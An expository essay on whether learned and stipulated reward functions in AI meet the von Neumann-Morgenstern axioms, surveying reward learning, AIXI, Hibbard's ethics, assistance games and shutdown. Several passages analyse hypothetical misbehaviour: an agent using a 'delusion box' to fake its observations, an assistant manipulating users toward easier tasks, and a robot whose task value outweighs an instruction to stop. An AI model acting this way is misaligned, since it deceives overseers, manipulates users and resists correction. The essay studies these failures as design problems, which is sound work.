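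Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one in over 25,000 pairs. This took them about 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better response. The training method then fitted differences in reward to the dollar amounts. In one experiment, labellers also said which of two whole models they preferred, where the models differed on only three prompts. Over 401 such tests, training on the dollar amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for training on simple choices. In ordinary training on the real data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often, but the one using dollar amounts did better when pairs with higher amounts were given more weight.

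A dollar amount is still not a VNM utility. The labellers never paid, and the amounts they stated may not match their preferences between gambles. The amounts can serve as VNM utilities only if a labeller would be indifferent between a certain improvement worth $5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of one worth $10 and a 50% chance of none. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work use choices between lotteries.

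Lotteries would fit easily into the Bradley-Terry model. Judges could compare a late delivery with a gamble between an on-time delivery and an injury, and the developers could vary the risk of injury until the judges split evenly. At that point the two options have equal expected reward, whatever θ is, so carelessness no longer sets the scale. The robot's designer would choose each option half the time at a risk of 0.0005, which recovers the calibrated utility. The method would also have the biases of the standard gamble, and with a group of judges it would show only the risk at which their opinion divides evenly.

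### Whether learned rewards are good enough

Practitioners know that the Bradley-Terry model is only approximate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls it a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. The paper describes a large effort to clean up preference data, which includes looking for inconsistent groups of labels before training. In its tests, labels that people and language models produced together reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone.

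Other evidence supports the practitioners. With enough data, both models in the van experiment led to nearly perfect driving, although the regret model needed fewer comparisons. In Whitfill and Slocum's test, simple choices identified the preferred language model in five of six cases. An agent also needs only the order of the rewards when it chooses between results that are certain and can always improve one without worsening another. For example, a chatbot that picks the best of ten finished answers to a single question can choose correctly even if its rewards are on the wrong scale.

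The scale matters when a policy risks something rare and serious, or when training must make one kind of answer worse to improve another. Better labels may not help in these cases. Removing nine-tenths of the wrong clicks about injuries would lower the robot's reward for an injury from −6.91 to −9.21, and the fast policy would still have a much higher expected reward. Average accuracy on new comparisons wouldn't reveal the fault, since the rewards already rank every pair of traces correctly.

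The check that exposed the flaws in the driving rewards would also expose the flaw in the robot's learned rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that it can partly test learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. The robot's learned rewards rank the fast policy above the careful one whenever the risk of injury is below 2.94/6.91, or about 43%. The designer can see that this is wrong without having calibrated anything.

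## Where AI design assumes the representation

The engineers who wrote the driving rewards chose some numbers and let the software average them. Much of the theory of AI starts the same way. Some authors stipulate a utility function as part of the problem. Others cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so their numbers are only as well justified as its four axioms. A few argue that a designer's preferences do meet the axioms, or ought to.

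AI began with goals rather than utilities. According to the history in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), John McCarthy proposed in 1958 that an agent should take any action it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. Such goals only divide outcomes into successes and failures, so they need no utility scale. But McCarthy's rule doesn't specify what the agent should do when no action is guaranteed to succeed.

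### The designer's problem as a number

Russell and Subramanian use a utility function that assigns a real number to each complete history of world states. They treat this function as external to both the agent and the environment, and say that it "defines the problem to be solved by the designer". The agent may contain a copy of it but doesn't have to.

In Russell and Subramanian's model, a given agent in a given environment always produces the same history, so chance enters only through the probability of each environment. For the delivery robot, somebody is behind the pallet in one environment out of a thousand. They define an agent's value as its utility averaged over the environments. This average ranks agents as the designer would only if the designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms. Russell and Subramanian credit Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern with formalizing rational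 choice, but they simply assume in their definition that the average is the measure of success.

Their main example is a mail-sorting machine that reads the address on each letter and has to pick a bin before the next letter arrives. The example assumes that the utility of a whole run is the sum of the utilities of the letters, which the axioms don't require. A designer who thought it worse to lose ten letters from one person than one letter from each of ten people could not express that preference with such a sum.

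### The textbook and the performance measure

Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) says that the right action is the one that makes an agent most successful, and calls the criteria for success the performance measure. According to *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, an agent whose utility function correctly reflects its performance measure will achieve the highest possible performance, averaged over the environments it could face.

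This is true, but it assumes that the performance measure already consists of numbers worth averaging. If the delivery robot's designer used the ranks 3, 2, 1 and 0 as a performance measure, a robot whose utility function matched it perfectly would still speed through the loading bay because of the fault in the performance measure.

In *Rational Decisions*, slides for a Berkeley course, Russell and Song ask how we know that averaging makes sense. They answer with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and list five axioms that an agent's preferences should meet. They justify transitivity with a money pump argument. The slides contain no reasons for the other four axioms, though a lecturer may well have given some in class.

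They also point out a case where a ranking is enough. Suppose one option leads to 0 or 40 and another to 20 or 30, each with even chances. An agent that plans for the worst case picks the second option, and still does if we square all the numbers. An agent that maximizes the average also picks the second option before squaring, by 25 to 20, but switches to the first afterwards, by 800 to 650. A designer who cared only about the worst possible trace could therefore do without a VNM utility.

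Russell and Song measure people's utilities with gambles, such as a one-in-a-million risk of instant death against a payment of $50. For machines, they advise: "We hard-wire utilities and let behaviors emerge". This reverses the order of the theorem, which starts with preferences and derives utilities from them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an engineer who starts with utilities would have preferred the behaviour they produce.

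The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* does more to defend the axioms. It argues for completeness on the grounds that an agent must act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This argument is weak, because a single choice doesn't show whether the agent prefers one outcome or has no ranking of the two. The textbook also suggests that a taste for gambling should be included in the description of the outcomes. It then leaves readers to judge whether the resulting definition of rationality matches their own.

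### AIXI's rewards and weights

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised to do well in any environment a computer program could generate. At each step the environment sends an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its observations so far, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter gets four-fifths of the probability. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. No real machine can do this, because no program can always tell whether another will finish running.

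Here the rewards come from the environment. As Hibbard says, such a utility function can't express ethical preferences. It serves a designer only if they can arrange for the rewards in each trace to add up to their own utility for that trace, and if they accept probabilities derived from program lengths.

Hutter proved that no other agent can earn more reward than AIXI in one environment without earning less in another. This guarantee is fairly weak, and it holds whether or not the rewards are worth having.

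The weights can matter as much as the utilities. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on those that short programs can generate. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, the computer it is written for. Hibbard showed in 2009 that, for any environment, we can choose a reference machine that makes every agent's intelligence almost exactly half its score in that environment, so an agent that is good at a single chosen game could count as highly intelligent.

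### From ranked histories to ranked lotteries

Hibbard wants designers to express ethics as a utility function over histories of actions and observations. He states the four axioms and the theorem correctly, then looks for weaker assumptions. Any complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of histories has a utility function. We can extend that function to lotteries by averaging, and the resulting lottery preferences satisfy continuity and independence. He concludes that completeness and transitivity are sufficient "if we are satisfied to derive lottery preferences from outcome preferences".

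Each step is correct, but many utility functions represent the same ranking, and they can imply different preferences between lotteries. The difference matters in Hibbard's own example, in which a police robot sees a gunman aiming at a victim and must decide whether to shoot. The table lists the nine outcomes from worst to best, with Hibbard's values and probabilities. The second column of values is a different set that ranks the outcomes in the same order.

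| Outcome | Hibbard's value | Other value | Probability if robot shoots | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gunman wounded, victim dead | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gunman unhurt, victim dead | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Gunman dead, victim wounded | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wounded | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gunman unhurt, victim wounded | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
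| Gunman dead, victim unhurt | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gunman wounded, victim unhurt | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both unhurt | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

With Hibbard's values, shooting scores 0.764 and holding fire scores 0.36, so the robot shoots. With the other values, shooting scores about 0.07 and holding fire about 0.12, so it holds fire. Few people would choose the other values, which make anything short of a bloodless result nearly worthless, but the ranking alone gives no reason to reject them.

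Completeness and transitivity are therefore enough to give an agent a utility function to act on, but they do not guarantee that the function represents what the designer wants when results are uncertain. Although Hibbard's "if" allows for this, his main justification for utilitarian ethics in AI does not, because it rests on his claim that utilities can express any ethical system with complete and transitive preferences among human histories. Utilities can express how such a system ranks histories, but they also add an attitude to risk that may not be part of the system.

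Hibbard thinks an agent can do without independence, at least if outcomes are histories. Because a history records the action taken, two different actions never lead to the same history, so their lotteries share no outcome. This is right about a single choice of action, but whole policies can share histories. Suppose a second policy for the sweeping robot differs from the original only in resting if the floor is still dirty after one sweep. The two policies produce the same traces with the same probabilities 94% of the time, and independence requires the designer to choose between them based only on the other 6%.

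Hibbard's formulas also assume independence, because the agent works backwards from the future and values each action by averaging the values of what might follow. He concedes that an agent without continuity or independence may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as the probabilities change.

In these formulas, the agent adds up the utility u(h) of each successive history as the run gets longer, discounting later terms, and maximises the expected total. The theorem's utility corresponds to this total rather than to u(h), so the expected total must rank lotteries over runs as the designer does.

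### A utility for the log or for the world

Hibbard's histories contain what the agent observed, so an agent could make its observations look better instead of improving the world. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it sees. Suppose the agent would get a reward of 1 at every step with the box and 0.8 on average without it. If it thinks the box exists with probability P, looking for the box is worth at least P. Ignoring the box is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), assuming perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore look for the box once P is above about 0.83.

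Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, assigns utility to the hidden states of the world as well as to the log. The agent learns a model of its environment, calculates the probability of each sequence of hidden states given the log, and averages the utilities of those sequences using these probabilities. This is the same fix as averaging over whether a scrap of paper covered the sweeping robot's sensor. Including hidden states is better than assigning utility to the log alone, but Hibbard still stipulates the utilities. The designer also has to describe in advance things that the agent's model will only later contain, such as people and their health.

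### Reward as the whole of a goal

David Silver and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Reward is Enough* (2021). According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), they held that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. Daniel Kasenberg and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that such a framing requires each state to include everything relevant from the past.

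In 2022, Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to using a single number as the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite them for the point that a scalar reward can't represent values with no common scale. Zhi-Xuan's group gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may have a preferential gap between the two. One alternative is to keep a separate reward for each value and combine them with a procedure, such as giving some values strict priority or keeping some within limits. The designer must still choose the procedure, but does so openly.

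Researchers mean different things by "reward", which is part of the difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several meanings, including how desirable a state is in itself, how useful it is for reaching something else, and a biological signal that promotes learning. They cite Satinder Singh and colleagues (2009) for a signal that promotes evolutionary success. Only some of these are candidates for a VNM utility. If a reward is just a training signal, it doesn't have to represent anybody's preferences, and the axioms apply instead to the designer's preferences about what the trained agent does.

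### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility function without knowing what it is. In a version that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off. They found that the robot's best choice depends on how uncertain it is and how rational the human is.

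Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −1, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8. Deferring to a human who never errs has an expected value of 0.9, because the human blocks the action when it would be harmful. If the human errs with probability e, the expected value of deferring is 0.9 − e, so the robot should defer only if the human errs less than 10% of the time.

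The standard game assumes that the human has a utility function, and so that their preferences meet the axioms. It also needs a common scale for the utilities of the possible humans, which the theorem doesn't provide. The robot averages over two possible humans, one who likes the action and one who dislikes it. Multiplying the second one's utilities by ten leaves that person's preferences unchanged, but lowers the score for acting at once from 0.8 to −0.1. Somebody therefore has to choose the scale, as a team must for its members before it can add up their utilities.

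*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops two of the axioms. It models the human as giving the robot information in the form of preferences between acts. It proves that if the human is fully rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will always stay under supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about the human's utilities.

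Assuming completeness causes problems when people have to pick the better of two answers they can't compare. They may choose differently next time, and the robot will treat them as irrational. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to allow for incomparable acts.

Continuity is a problem for shutting the robot down. If the robot's utility adds the value of the task to the value of obeying, a valuable enough task can outweigh an instruction to stop. One proposed solution is lexicographic utilities, which give the instruction strict priority over the task. A large finite penalty for disobeying would work just as well if the robot is sure it has received the instruction and the value of tasks has an upper limit. If the robot is unsure whether it has received the instruction, strict priority could keep it from working at all, much as it kept the delivery robot in the depot.

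### Where the support comes from

Pitis, like Bowling and colleagues, derives numbers from preferences, so a designer can examine each condition before accepting the result. Abel and Ho treat even the usual formula, an expected sum of discounted rewards, as one commitment among several. They point out that a preference does not determine a reward function until someone has decided how rewards combine.

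| Text | What gets a number | What the numbers require | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Subramanian | History of the world's states | The four axioms | Stipulated |
| Russell and Song | Outcome | The four axioms, in a list of five | Theorem cited, with an argument for transitivity |
| *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* | Outcome | The four axioms, in a list of six | Theorem proved, with short arguments for several axioms |
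| AIXI, as Hibbard describes it | Reward at each step | The four axioms, discounting, and weights from program length | Stipulated |
| Hibbard, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* | History of actions and observations | The four axioms and discounting | Theorem cited, then averaging stipulated |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Act | Neither completeness nor continuity | Arguments for dropping both |
| Pitis | State paired with a policy | The four axioms and three more | Derived from preferences |
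| Bowling and colleagues | Trace, then each step | The four axioms and a fifth | Derived from preferences |

### What choosing a utility leaves open

One defence of stipulating a utility is convenience. Russell and Subramanian subtract a fixed amount of utility for each second some agents spend thinking, then admit that no real task works like this, because utilities have a finite range and the deductions can't add up forever. They call it a useful approximation for short times and small deductions. Even critics such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues value utility functions for being compact. A list of comparisons between whole histories would take far too much space and help little in a new situation.

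This does not prove that the approximation is close enough where it matters. For the delivery robot, lowering the utility of a late delivery by 0.001 reverses the choice of route.

Games may have made stipulating utilities look safer than it is. Russell and Song suggest +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With only two possible results, any two numbers in the right order will do, as long as the designer prefers a higher chance of winning. A draw needs a third number, and then the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter. Chess tournaments settle this by awarding half a point for a draw, but there is no such rule for deliveries.

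Another defence is that designers are free to choose their utilities. A designer who decides to rank lotteries by the average of u adopts preferences that satisfy all four axioms, so those preferences are consistent. There may also have been no earlier preference that the chosen utilities could misrepresent. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% preferred the certain option. Only 22% preferred it when the same choice was worded as 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. People whose answers change with the wording in this way have no settled preference for a utility function to represent.

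Choosing u would at least give the designer a consistent answer, but the designer might not endorse that answer after seeing the risks it entails. The teams that wrote the driving rewards were also free to choose them, and most chose rewards that were higher for a guaranteed crash than for staying parked.

Hibbard offers a third defence, this one of completeness. Societies regularly make comparisons that people say they can't make, such as when they decide how much to spend on one person's education or health care. If designers don't give a powerful AI system a complete set of preferences, some non-human process will fill the gaps. This is a good reason to make the comparisons that matter in advance, but a machine can also ask a person when it reaches a gap, as the robot in an assistance game does. The argument also doesn't support independence or continuity.

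### Expected utility as a standard for machines

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that designers should build and judge AI systems as maximisers of expected utility. They argue, in part, that rationality doesn't require completeness. Many decision theorists, they say, ask only that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that someone could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. The delivery robot's designer, who has a strict and a lenient utility, meets this standard, since either utility would fill the gaps. Under this weaker standard, designers may still stipulate a single utility, but they can't claim that rationality requires it.

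Another objection is that maximising expected utility often takes too much computation. Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can choose in line with the axioms in a reasonable amount of time.

Russell and Subramanian had in effect answered this objection in the 1990s. A chess program that always found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so they ask for the best program that a given machine can run, and use the utility function only to compare programs. In one example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The 7-second procedure gives the best answers but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so it averages 0.21. The 5-second procedure meets it half the time and averages 0.25. Neither procedure calculates an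 expected utility. The reply works if the designer uses the utility function to compare programs, but it doesn't help anyone who expects the machine itself to satisfy the axioms.

An assistant that does many kinds of task might also have an incentive to influence which ones its user requests. This could happen if a designer gives it a separate reward for each kind of task and has it maximise the total. Suppose easy tasks earn 1 per step and hard ones 0.2, and the user would normally split ten steps evenly, for a total of 6. If the assistant can spend one step persuading the user to ask only for easy tasks, it earns 9. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving the assistant no preference between runs with different sequences of tasks. They adapt this from Thornley's work on shutdown, and it would probably have some of the same drawbacks, since the assistant would also be indifferent to changes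 of task that the user would welcome.

In the example, the sum of task rewards isn't the VNM utility of a designer who dislikes manipulation, because that designer gives low utility to traces in which the assistant manipulates the user. The example therefore doesn't count against utilities for traces in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that designers can make complete preferences safe, perhaps by balancing the rewards for different tasks or keeping the system uncertain about its utility function. They argue that designers shouldn't treat such preferences as the only option.

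Their deepest objection is that expected utility theory doesn't tell anyone what to prefer. They would align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects agree on them. Changing whose judgement counts doesn't change the theorem's conditions. A standard that left some lotteries unranked, or forbade some acts whatever the odds, would still have no VNM utility.
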